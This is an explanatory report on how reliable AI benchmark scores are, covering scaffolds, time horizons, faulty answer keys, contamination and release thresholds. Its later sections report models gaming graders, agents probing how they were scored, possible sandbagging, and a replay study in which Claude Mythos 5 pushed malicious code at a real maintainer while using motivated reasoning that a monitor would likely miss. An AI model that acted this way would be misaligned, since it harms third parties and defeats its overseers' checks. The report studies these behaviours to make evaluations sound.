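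Above that level, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6, so fewer crashes can't explain the whole gain. The extra memory was also making the tasks easier, because agents had begun to succeed with methods that need a lot of it, such as installing large software packages, starting resource-heavy extra processes or running memory-intensive tests.

The effect of extra memory depends on the benchmark. SWE-bench problems need less memory, and on 227 of them, with ten runs each, five times the usual memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

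Anthropic recommends that benchmark makers specify, for each task, the resources a container is guaranteed and a higher limit at which the system may kill it. The gap should be wide enough to prevent accidental crashes but narrow enough that scores at the two levels are about the same. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended resources met both conditions. Anthropic also suggests being sceptical of leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the configurations match.

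Time limits can have a similar effect, since a slow server leaves an agent with fewer steps before the deadline. Anthropic has noticed scores changing with the time of day, probably because of traffic on its servers, but has not measured the effect. A developer comparing a candidate with its predecessor can reduce this problem by alternating their runs, so that server slowdowns affect both models.

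### How much the scaffold matters

The scaffold can matter far more than chance between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues tested each model with R2E-Gym and with nano-agent, a minimal scaffold of their own. These are the averages over ten passes at each model's recommended temperature:

| Model | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 16.4% | 23.9% |
| DeepSWE-preview | 31.4% | 34.4% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 34.9% |

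DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2 are practically tied when run with R2E-Gym, but Devstral-2 is 32 points ahead with nano-agent. Running the benchmark a hundred times with R2E-Gym alone could have produced a tiny standard error without revealing that the gap depends on the scaffold. The design of the scaffolds may not be the whole cause, because nano-agent allowed 500 tool calls per run and R2E-Gym only 100.

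Which scaffold is better depends on the model. Moving from nano-agent to R2E-Gym raised Qwen3-32B's score but nearly halved Devstral-2's. Using the same scaffold for two models makes a comparison consistent, but it can still favour one of them.

The Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard includes several models that different teams entered with different scaffolds:

| Model | Scaffolds | Gap between highest and lowest score |
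|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 15 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 8 points |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 3 | 6 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 4 points |

Chance could explain most of a 4-point gap among four scaffolds, but not most of a 22-point gap between two. The choice of scaffold changed Claude Haiku 4.5's score by more than four times the 5 points that separated fifth place from thirteenth.

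Folding such effects into a standard error would be misleading, because developers don't pick scaffolds at random. For a regression test, the developer can keep the scaffold that users will have and report only that result. For a dangerous capability, the developer should use the strongest scaffold available. If the choice remains uncertain, separate scores for each scaffold are more informative to decision-makers than a single average with a wide interval.

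### METR's time horizon

The nonprofit evaluator METR summarises many of its agentic results as a time horizon instead of a success rate. An agent's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the agent would complete half the time. It does not measure how long the agent can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

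To calculate a horizon, METR first needs the human time for each task. It pays skilled professionals to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the agent several times on each task and fits a curve for the probability of success:

P(success) = 1 / ( 1 + (t / h)^β )

Here t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For example, if h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the agent has an 80% chance of completing tasks that take a person about 71 minutes.

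An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its chance of success can vary widely from task to task. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on that last group, the within-task correlation was about 0.67, close to the value in the worked example.

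**The bootstrap.** METR's older suite, which it used until autumn 2026, has about 230 tasks in 80 families of similar tasks. METR (2026) describes a three-level bootstrap in a March note on how modelling choices affect the results. The bootstrap draws families with replacement, then tasks within each chosen family, then runs within each chosen task, and fits the curve again. Repeating this many times gives the confidence interval. The bootstrap resamples families as well as tasks because an agent that can do one task in a family can often do the others.

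Resampling runs as well as tasks counts some of the run-to-run variation twice, because each task's observed average already includes it. The effect is usually small. In the example with 100 tasks, it would raise the standard error from 4.0 to 4.2 points.

The interval often extends by a factor of two in both directions, so a 12-hour horizon could have an interval from 6 to 24 hours. METR considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty. The 230 tasks range in length from one second to more than 20 hours, so few are near a strong agent's horizon.

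A few tasks can change a model's measured horizon by hours. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was 11 hours and 59 minutes on the whole suite, but 7 hours and 11 minutes without the 15% of tasks that are public. Five long research tasks accounted for nearly all the difference. METR suspects that the change mostly reflects how few tasks there are, because Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 also does well on similar tasks elsewhere.

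The curve fitted to the results also adds uncertainty. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded in every run of tasks under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled. This happened because the original curve was flatter to fit a few failures on easy tasks, and without those failures a steeper curve fitted best. Across a range of reasonable curves, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5.

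In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 26 models using a more flexible curve than METR's. They found that tasks which take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks which take two minutes. In that range, a small change in an agent's success rate can change its time horizon a lot. An increase in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller advance than an increase from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold.

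**Errors in the human times.** METR's bootstrap treats the human times as exact, but experts had to estimate the times for 29% of the tasks because there were too few valid human results. METR calculates that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. Its rough correction for errors in the human times lowers the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, though METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere between 0% and 60%.

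ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the trend is more robust than individual horizons. Including the uncertainty in human times widens the intervals by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas METR's correction lowers them. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that makes all the human times too long by the same factor raises every model's horizon in the same proportion and does not change the doubling time.

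By May 2026 the older tasks were too easy for the best models, and METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It has since built harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the longest horizon of any public model was 27 hours in November, measured on new tasks whose answers can be checked. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

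At that pace, an interval with a factor of two on each side covers about seven months of progress. Two models released a few months apart can therefore have overlapping intervals even if the newer one is clearly better. METR calculates each model's interval separately, but the models attempt the same tasks. A developer comparing two models can therefore resample the same tasks for both and calculate the ratio of the newer model's horizon to the older one's each time. If 95% of the ratios are above 1, the newer model's lead is unlikely to be due to METR's choice of tasks.

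## Checking that a score measures what it claims to

A score can be precise and still be wrong, because its standard error does not reflect flaws in the test. Suppose 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 items have wrong answer keys, and a model knows the correct answer to 90% of the items, faulty or not. It is marked wrong on every faulty item and scores 81%, with a 95% interval from 78.6% to 83.4%. The bootstrap gives the same interval, because it resamples the faulty items along with the sound ones. With ten times as many items and the same share of faults, the interval would shrink to 80.2–81.8% and still exclude 90%.

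A score is valid for a claim if it is high or low for the reason the claim assumes. For example, a low physics score supports the claim that a model is weak at physics only if the questions, answer key and grader are sound and the model performed as well as it could.

### Wrong answer keys

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists audit six benchmarks, each reviewing problems from their own subfield. For four of the benchmarks, they reviewed the questions on which the grader had rejected every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Very few of the 308 apparent errors were the model's:

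| Cause of the apparent error | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty question or reference answer | 194 | 63% |
| Grader rejected a correct answer | 95 | 31% |
| Model was wrong | 19 | 6% |

In one problem about a rope around three balls, the model gave the tension as P/(3√6) and the answer key gave √6P/18. The two expressions are equal, but the grader compared their form and gave no credit.

On HLE-Physics, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the audit. The rise is less impressive than it looks because the auditors removed 86 of the 202 questions, and the model had failed all 86 in the audit's runs. Removing them would raise the score to 82% even if nothing else changed, since 47.3% of 202 is an average of 95.5 correct answers, and only 116 questions remain. The auditors also did not look for faults in questions the model got right.

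CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions on condensed matter theory, gives better evidence. Physicists reviewed every question, regardless of how the model had answered it. They repaired 29, removed only one and kept the same grader. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%, which is outside the ordinary 95% interval around the first score (47% to 75%).

Faults can also distort a comparison between models. On PHYBench, another of the six, Gemini 3.1 Pro led GPT-5.6 Sol by 46.5% to 26.5% before the audit, but afterwards they were about level, at 89.9% and 90.2%. Removing questions can explain only about 4 points of GPT-5.6 Sol's rise, so most of Gemini's lead apparently arose because the grader marked GPT-5.6 Sol down more for how it wrote its formulas.

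Few developers can afford to have experts read every item. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) examines a test of choosing a word's meaning in context. A panel of models ranked 4,917 items by how strongly their answers contradicted the answer key, and experts then judged only the most suspicious items, under a rule fixed beforehand. This method may miss an error in the key if the models make the same mistake as the person who wrote it, because no expert then checks the item.

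*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looks for test items that may be wrong. Item response theory estimates how difficult each item is and how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. An item should be checked if strong models fail it more often than weak ones. The flagged items had three common problems: a rule used to build the benchmark had marked the worse answer as correct, the item had no single best answer, or the error came from an older benchmark. For example, mistakes in GSM8K and MMLU-Pro reappeared in newer tests built from them, so even a recent benchmark can have errors in its answer key.

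The tests used to check a score can also be faulty. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes a test of whether scores changed with the format of the question. The code recorded a new style for the option labels, but the function that built the prompt did not use it. On two benchmarks, TruthfulQA and BBQ, none of the format changes reached the model. An evaluator could have compared identical prompts and concluded that the scores were robust to changes in format.

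### Contamination

A model that trained on a benchmark's items or their solutions can score well without the ability the benchmark should measure. One way to detect this contamination on a static benchmark is to correct errors in the answer key and rescore the model. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* points out that a model that had memorised the published labels would still give the old answers to items whose labels had been corrected. Its accuracy should therefore drop on exactly those items.

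Evaluators can also try to get a model to recite the test. OpenAI did this with SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 bug reports, and described the results in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). For each task, GPT-5 had 15 turns to draw details out of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash, and could change its approach after each reply. Because GPT-5 knew the reference fix, a judge model checked the strongest cases for signs that GPT-5 had given the answer away. For some tasks, all three models could reproduce the reference fix or specific wording from the task description. Gemini did so in one case when given only the task's ID.

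A model that recites a benchmark answer must have seen it before, but the recitation does not show how much this exposure raised the model's score. A better clue is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description does not ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered roughly which version of the software had introduced this parameter. If memory explained all 31 successes, it would add 6.2 percentage points to a score on a 500-task benchmark, slightly more than the best published score had gained in the previous six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%).

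Benchmark makers can make contamination less likely by password-protecting the files or including a canary string, a unique marker that lets developers filter the files out of training data. Both methods rely on other people to handle the files carefully. Writing new items and keeping them private gives stronger protection, but outsiders then cannot check the answer key. For example, the official answers to CritPt, a set of 70 research-level physics problems, are secret, so Ansari and colleagues had to work out their own answers to 56 of the problems. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% against those answers, before any repairs to the questions. The published score on all 70 was 32.3%. The questions, key and grading procedure all differed, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the 50-point gap comes from errors in the official key.

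A developer can reduce this problem by keeping the items private but paying independent experts to check them.

### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the models being compared all score near the maximum. On the repaired PHYBench, Claude Fable 5 scored 87.6%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 89.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol 90.2%. With 87 questions, the standard error of each score is about 3 points, so the test can no longer separate them. The remaining faulty labels also matter more, because when the leading models are within a point of one another, as in the word-meaning test, a few percent of wrong labels can decide which comes first.

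A saturated benchmark can still detect regressions, but not improvements. In a test of dangerous capabilities, a near-perfect score shows that the model can do the tasks in the test, but not how much more it could do.

The remedy is to write harder items, and test writers can get ideas for them from the few questions that models still miss. In one particle-physics problem, GPT-5.6 Sol found the three correct factors in all four attempts, then added their reciprocals instead of the factors themselves. Ansari and colleagues found several cases like this, in which the model did the physics correctly but answered a related question.

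### Defective coding tasks

OpenAI's other reason for giving up SWE-bench Verified was faulty tests. It had built the benchmark in 2024 by filtering an older set of problems, with three experts reviewing each one. For the new audit, at least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

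In 49 of those tasks, the tests required one particular implementation. One task was to change pylint, a tool that checks Python code, and the tests imported a function called `get_annotation` that the description never mentioned, so any solution with a different function name failed. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that nobody had requested. One of these was based on a code change that fixed three problems, but the description covered only one of them.

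The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for o3, but the 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the full 500. If a model could not legitimately pass any of them, its score would level off at about 84%, and developers might mistake this ceiling for a limit of the model. Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* results page, and runs only the 484 tasks it has validated on its own infrastructure.

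In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too and reported the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Investigator agents with access to the code, supervised by a researcher, judged 200 of them broken. Human engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. A second version of SWE-bench Pro has since appeared, and *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) lists it among its references.

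Frontier models had already reached 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must be passing broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the benchmark. Some of those passes may be undeserved, because tests with low coverage accept incomplete fixes. The engineers named low coverage as the most common fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. A developer therefore can't correct the score by adding points for broken tasks.

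Datacurve, which has a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, also audited SWE-bench Pro and found that the automatic graders were wrong in roughly a third of the runs it reviewed, according to VentureBeat. Datacurve benefits if people lose confidence in SWE-bench Pro, but OpenAI had no rival benchmark to promote and had to retract its own advice. Their figures are similar but measure different things, because OpenAI counted tasks and Datacurve counted runs. DeepSWE is meant to avoid the same faults. According to Epoch AI, it has 113 newly written tasks and handwritten graders that check what the software does instead of how the agent wrote it.

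### What repairing Terminal-Bench changed

Careful authors still produce faulty tasks. Before the release of Terminal-Bench 2.0, its makers used human reviewers, language models and deliberate attempts to cheat to look for problems. Within months, users had more than 50 open reports of defects. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, audited all 89 tasks and found problems in 28, some of which had more than one:

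| Defect | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and tests disagree | 16 | The tests required a database file to stay identical, byte for byte, but the instructions didn't say so |
| Drift | 12 | A software package or website that the task relied on changed after release |
| Unsuitable environment | 8 | Memory or disk space was too tight for the reference solution |

The simplest check was to run each task's reference solution. If a solution known to be correct fails, something is wrong with the task or its environment. This check caught the drift, which the model auditors often missed. The automated audit flagged 35 tasks, of which 20 were on the final list of repairs (57.1% precision), and missed eight others on the list (71.4% recall). These figures may overstate the audit's accuracy, because it had helped to produce the list. Maintainers reviewed every proposed repair.

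The researchers then ran 19 agents on the old version and the repaired one, Terminal-Bench 2.1. Scores rose by up to 12 points, and five tasks accounted for more than 60% of the total change in success rates on the repaired tasks. Before the repairs, agents passed those five at most 15% of the time, often because the tests rejected valid solutions. Afterwards, they passed them more than half the time. A few repairs made tasks stricter, and the two weakest agents scored slightly lower.

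The agents' ranking barely changed between the two versions. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.958, with a 95% interval from 0.881 to 0.979, and no agent moved more than three places.

So defects like these do more harm to a fixed threshold than to a ranking. The line that best fits the 19 agents is

new score = 2.1 + 1.04 × old score.

By this formula, an agent that scores 56% on the old version would score about 60% on the new one. If the threshold for release is 60%, the agent falls short of it on the old version and reaches it on the new one, even though its rank may be the same. If the threshold marks a dangerous capability, the faulty old version would make the model look safe.

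The ranking is only roughly reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code scaffold gained over 7 points more than the formula predicts and climbed three places. Such shifts matter most when comparing a candidate with its predecessor, because the two are usually close together.

### When to rerun, regrade or reuse

If a benchmark can change, a score means little without its version number. Terminal-Bench 4.0 introduced a rule that shows what users must do after each update. Versions have three numbers, and the Terminal-Bench team explains what a change in each one requires:

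| Number that changes | What changed | What to do with old results |
|---|---|---|
| First (4.0.0 to 5.0.0) | Anything the agent encounters, such as tasks, prompts, tools, data or resources | Rerun the agents |
| Second (4.0.0 to 4.1.0) | Only the grading, for example a test that was too strict or open to cheating | Grade the saved runs again |
| Third (4.0.0 to 4.0.1) | Documentation, or a fix that leaves the task and its grading as they were, such as fixing the version of a software package | Reuse the scores |

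Regrading is much cheaper than rerunning, but it works only if the developer saved the data required for grading. For many agentic tasks, that means the final files or a copy of the container, because a new test may depend on information that is not in the transcript.

The first number changed in version 4.0 because the team altered the tasks and their resource limits. The team fixed 19 tasks and removed eight: two that were saturated, two that models refused, two with public solutions, and two with unresolved quality or compatibility problems. It considers a task saturated when the latest-generation models of every class and family solve it five times out of five.

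Removing easy tasks from a benchmark lowers scores even when the models haven't changed. An agent that solves 37 of 74 tasks scores 50%, but removing two tasks that every agent solves lowers its score to 35 of 72, or 48.6%. A developer who compares a candidate model's score on the new version with its predecessor's published score on the old one could wrongly conclude that the candidate is worse.

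### When the model responds to the test

Sound tasks and graders are not enough if the model treats the test differently from real work. The effect depends on what it does and which claim the developer wants to make:

| What the model does | Likely effect | Claim that it can or will do something dangerous | Claim that it can't or won't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games the grader | Success rate too high | Weaker until someone confirms the successes | Little affected |
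| Recognises a simulation and treats harm as unreal | Too much misconduct | Weaker for conduct, little affected for ability | Little affected |
| Recognises a test of its conduct and behaves well | Too little misconduct | Little affected | Much weaker |
| Underperforms on purpose | Success rate too low | Little affected | Much weaker |

Gaming means satisfying the grader without doing the task, for example by writing code that returns the expected outputs only for the tested inputs. The agents in OpenAI's July incident went further and tried to find out how the evaluation scored them. Evaluators can read the successful runs and also run an agent that does nothing, which should fail every task. When an evaluation tests for a dangerous capability, the cheating may itself be important evidence, because an agent that breaks into the grading server instead of solving the assigned task has still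 shown that it can break into a server.

Test recognition is harder to detect, because a model can recognize a test without saying so. Evaluators search its reasoning for remarks about being tested, and ask it afterwards what the test was for. Neither method shows whether recognizing the test changed what the model did. A controlled replay can give better evidence. The evaluator restarts a run from a chosen point, changes one piece of information and compares the results.

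### The UK AI Security Institute's replay study

In the worst part of the institute's July incident, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means slipping malicious code into software that other people install. The model had called the project's maintainer a "persona", so it might have mistaken a real person for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that explanation in October:

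1. They took the transcript up to the point where the model was about to submit the malicious code, and condensed it into a summary, as scaffolds routinely do in long runs.
2. They removed misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the evaluation, or that the agent was on the real internet.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another model made up the results of its tool calls, so nothing reached the internet.
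4. Separately, they gave it the same summary and asked whether the attack was within scope and would harm a real person.

They used nine different numbers of clarifications, from none to 16, with 25 runs of each.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but even with 16 clarifications it still attacked in all 25 runs. This suggests that a lack of information was not the only reason it attacked. The researchers then added a section to the summary headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it still attacked in three of 25 runs (Wilson interval 4% to 30%). The instruction clearly helped, but it is not reliable enough to use alone.

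When asked whether the maintainer was real, the model often gave poor reasons for doubting it. It inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for Claude, although many human programmers have such files. Sometimes it treated dates in 2026 as a sign that the world was fake, though the model was released that year. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they couldn't check because they had no access to the training process.

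Six of the seven models in the main comparison attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person. The result depends partly on which question the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in just three models.

The researchers also tested eight models in 100 new simulated cybersecurity challenges, each with a stated target, and counted how often the models tried to deliver malicious code to someone other than the target.

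| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | What complicates the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Little: it raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | It said that its tool results were fabricated in 89% of runs |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | It ran out of context in 153 of 200 runs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | It said that its tool results were fabricated in 24% of runs |
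| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | It suspected an alignment test more often than Mythos 5 did |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Same as Opus 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Same as Opus 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | When it stopped, it mostly cited practical obstacles |

The two zeros are weaker evidence of safety than they appear. GPT-5.5 might have gone further if the attack had been easier. Opus 5.5 never attacked in 300 runs, and the Wilson interval would put its attack rate below 3.7% even if the three runs of each scenario always agreed. But that limit applies only to situations the model treats the same way it treated these. The researchers could not tell whether the newer Claude models were better behaved or just better at recognising the test.

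GPT-6 Astra's 32% has the opposite problem, since the model might behave better if real people were at risk. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat such misconduct as important evidence. In the July incident, Mythos 5 also wrongly described its target as simulated. OpenAI has found signs of the same suspicion in 0.76% of its internal use, where the work was real.

The study is itself limited because Claude Opus 5 simulated the environment and classified the results while also being one of the models under test. Much of the analysis also relies on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what drove their actions.

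### Deliberate underperformance

A model that expects a high score to delay its release or bring restrictions could fail on purpose, which researchers often call sandbagging. Unlike a refusal, this kind of failure looks like an honest attempt. Sandbagging matters most when evaluators use a low score to rule out a capability.

The replay method can test for this too. Suppose a developer gives a model the same 200 tasks twice, once with a note saying that a high score will lead to restrictions and once with a neutral note of the same length. The model solves 84 tasks with the neutral note and 60 with the warning. With the warning, it fails 34 tasks that it solved with the neutral note and solves ten that it had failed. McNemar's test gives a p-value below 0.001. The warning therefore changed the model's performance, but someone has to read the runs to see whether the model hid its ability or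 openly refused.

Finding no difference between the two versions is weaker evidence, because a model that recognises both as tests could underperform equally in each. Developers can also fine-tune a copy of the model on a few similar tasks. If its success rate jumps, the model probably had the ability already.

A transcript may show an agent planning to fail, or finding the solution and submitting something else. Reviewers need to compare the agent's actions with its stated reasons, because convincing reasons can mislead a monitor. After one of its own incidents, Anthropic concluded that its monitoring model would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's conduct, because Mythos 5's invalid reasoning made the conduct look acceptable.

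A review can also leave out relevant transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first search of about 141,000 transcripts in which the company believed Claude could have had internet access. That search found three incidents. Anthropic discovered a fourth in another set of transcripts, from runs that also turned out to have had access. The wider search described earlier started from 481 million transcripts and selected them by signs in the transcripts, such as public web addresses, rather than by an assumption about which runs had been online.

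### Checks before using a score

The cheap checks come first, because a failure there can make the expensive ones unnecessary.

1. Write down the claim the score has to support, and whether a score that is too high or one that is too low would do more harm.
2. Confirm that the candidate and its predecessor took the same version of the test. If not, rerun or regrade the older results as the version change requires.
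3. Read some finished prompts. If the test compares two formats or instructions, make sure that the prompts actually differ.
4. On an agentic test, run the reference solution and an agent that does nothing. Repair or remove any task where the first fails or the second passes.
5. See how close the models are to the ceiling. If they are all near it, do not use the test to claim an improvement or to rule out a capability.
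6. Have experts review a random sample of items, as well as those that every strong model fails. The random sample gives the overall fault rate. Finding no faults in 50 items still allows a rate of up to 7%.
7. Look for contamination. Ask the model to recite items from their IDs, compare its scores on public and unpublished items, and examine successes that required information missing from the task.
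8. Read the successful runs before claiming that the model has a dangerous capability, and the failed runs before claiming that it lacks one. Confirm that the review includes every run.
9. Count how often the model mentions a test or a simulation. For the runs that matter most, change that information in a replay and see whether the behaviour changes.
10. Recalculate the score and its error bar without the faulty items, using the same remaining items for both models. If the two versions of the score fall on opposite sides of the release threshold, repair the test and run it again.

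## Turning results into a release decision

Suppose a developer plans to put stricter safeguards on any model that can complete 20% of a set of hacking tasks. A candidate completes 16 of 100 different tasks, and the 95% Wilson interval runs from 10.1% to 24.4%. The model scored below the threshold, but its true rate could be above it. If the developer has not decided beforehand how to treat such a result, it can choose the interpretation that best fits its launch schedule.

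### Writing the gate in advance

The people who write the gate should settle five things before anyone runs the test:

- **The claim.** "The model is safe" is too vague to test. "Without human help, the model cannot take over a defended company network" is specific enough.
- **The threshold.** This is the success rate, or the loss of accuracy, at which the decision changes.
- **The comparison.** The gate has to specify whether the developer compares the threshold with the score itself or with one end of its interval.
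- **The elicitation.** For a dangerous capability, this includes the scaffold, the tools, the token budget and whether safeguards are on.
- **The consequences.** A pass, a fail and an unclear result each need an agreed next step.

Unclear results need the most care because the obvious response is to test again. Suppose a candidate whose true success rate is exactly 20% has a 2.5% chance of passing on one batch of 100 tasks. If the team may run up to ten batches and stop at the first pass, that chance rises to 23%. A gate can allow a second batch, but the team should decide in advance how many batches to run and how to combine their results.

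### Which end of the interval to use

The table shows how often three models would pass a gate with a 20% threshold, if each attempted 100 independent tasks once.

| The candidate passes if | Successes allowed | True rate 10% | True rate 20% | True rate 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The upper limit is below 20% | 12 or fewer | 80% | 2.5% | Under 0.1% |
| The score is below 20% | 19 or fewer | 99.8% | 46% | 0.9% |
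| The lower limit is not above 20% | 27 or fewer | Over 99.9% | 97% | 30% |

The candidate with 16 successes fails the gate in the top row and passes the other two.

Using the upper limit of the confidence interval requires the developer to show that the model lacks the capability. With the lower limit, the model passes unless the test shows that it has the capability. A gate that uses only the score doesn't account for uncertainty, so a model whose true score is right at the threshold passes about half the time.

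The choice also affects how much testing a developer will want to do. With only ten tasks, no result can pass the upper-limit rule, because even zero successes give an upper limit of 27.8%. The lower-limit rule, like the "no significant drop" rule discussed earlier, is easier to pass with a small test. A model could complete four of the ten tasks and still pass.

A sensible default is to use the end of the interval that is less favourable to the developer's claim. This is the upper limit on the success rate if the claim is that a model lacks a dangerous capability, and the lower limit on accuracy if the claim is that it is accurate enough for a product. The non-inferiority test described earlier follows the same principle.

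### When the agent never succeeds

If an agent fails n independent attempts, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is the value of p that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

At any higher success rate, a run of n failures would happen less than 5% of the time. Solving for n gives ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), rounded up:

| To put the upper limit below | Failures needed, with no success | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
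|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 59 | 99.4% |
| 1% | 299 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 9.5% |

The figure of 299 is lower than the 381 items given earlier for a Wilson interval mainly because that interval is two-sided and allows a 2.5% error at each end. A rule-out claim concerns only the upper end, so the full 5% error can be allowed there. The gate's definition should state whether its limit is one-sided or two-sided. A single success increases the number of attempts needed to 46 for a limit below 10% and 473 for one below 1%.

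The last column shows why a 1% limit may not be reassuring. An attacker who can try 100 times, with a 1% chance each time, succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. To keep that probability below 10%, the success rate per attempt must be about 0.1%, and establishing that rate requires 2,844 failed attempts with no successes.

These failures also have to come from different tasks. After 299 failed attempts on one simulated network, a developer can put the model's success rate on that network below 1%, but has learned very little about other networks. For the reason given earlier, even 300 runs spread over 20 networks may count as only 20 independent attempts, in which case the upper limit on the success rate is 13.9%.

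TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that government agencies obtained a result of this kind for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In 41 tasks on flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choosing. The strongest comparison models did so in an average of 20 tasks. If the tasks were independent, the upper limit on Kimi K3's success rate is 7.0%. But that limit covers only attacks on V8, and according to the headline, the model completed an attack on a simulated network.

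Small tests can miss unwanted behaviour in the same way. At the rate UK AISI reported for its July incident (10 of 122 runs), an evaluator with five independent runs would have had a 65% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

### How three companies use test results

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies with a published policy on severe risks. Most of the policies define capability thresholds, which the company compares with its evaluation results. The thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe what a model could do in the world, so someone still has to judge whether a model's scores show that it has crossed one.

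Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. One threshold covers models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Another, for automated AI research, is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The company also counts this second threshold as met if it observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in AI capabilities and automation is a plausible cause.

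Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that the risk is contained, but it does not promise to follow all its industry recommendations unilaterally. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too.

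Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has this form. It argues for claims such as "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", then lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Critics can dispute each claim separately, but they can't recalculate the conclusion from the scores as they could with a numerical gate.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two capability levels. A model with High capability "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and one with Critical capability could open "unprecedented new pathways". Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a High model needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a Critical model also needs them during development, even if the company has no plans to deploy it.

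OpenAI rates a model's cyberattack capability as Critical if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when "given only a high level desired goal". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, points out that OpenAI gives no details there of the evaluations it will use. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework again.

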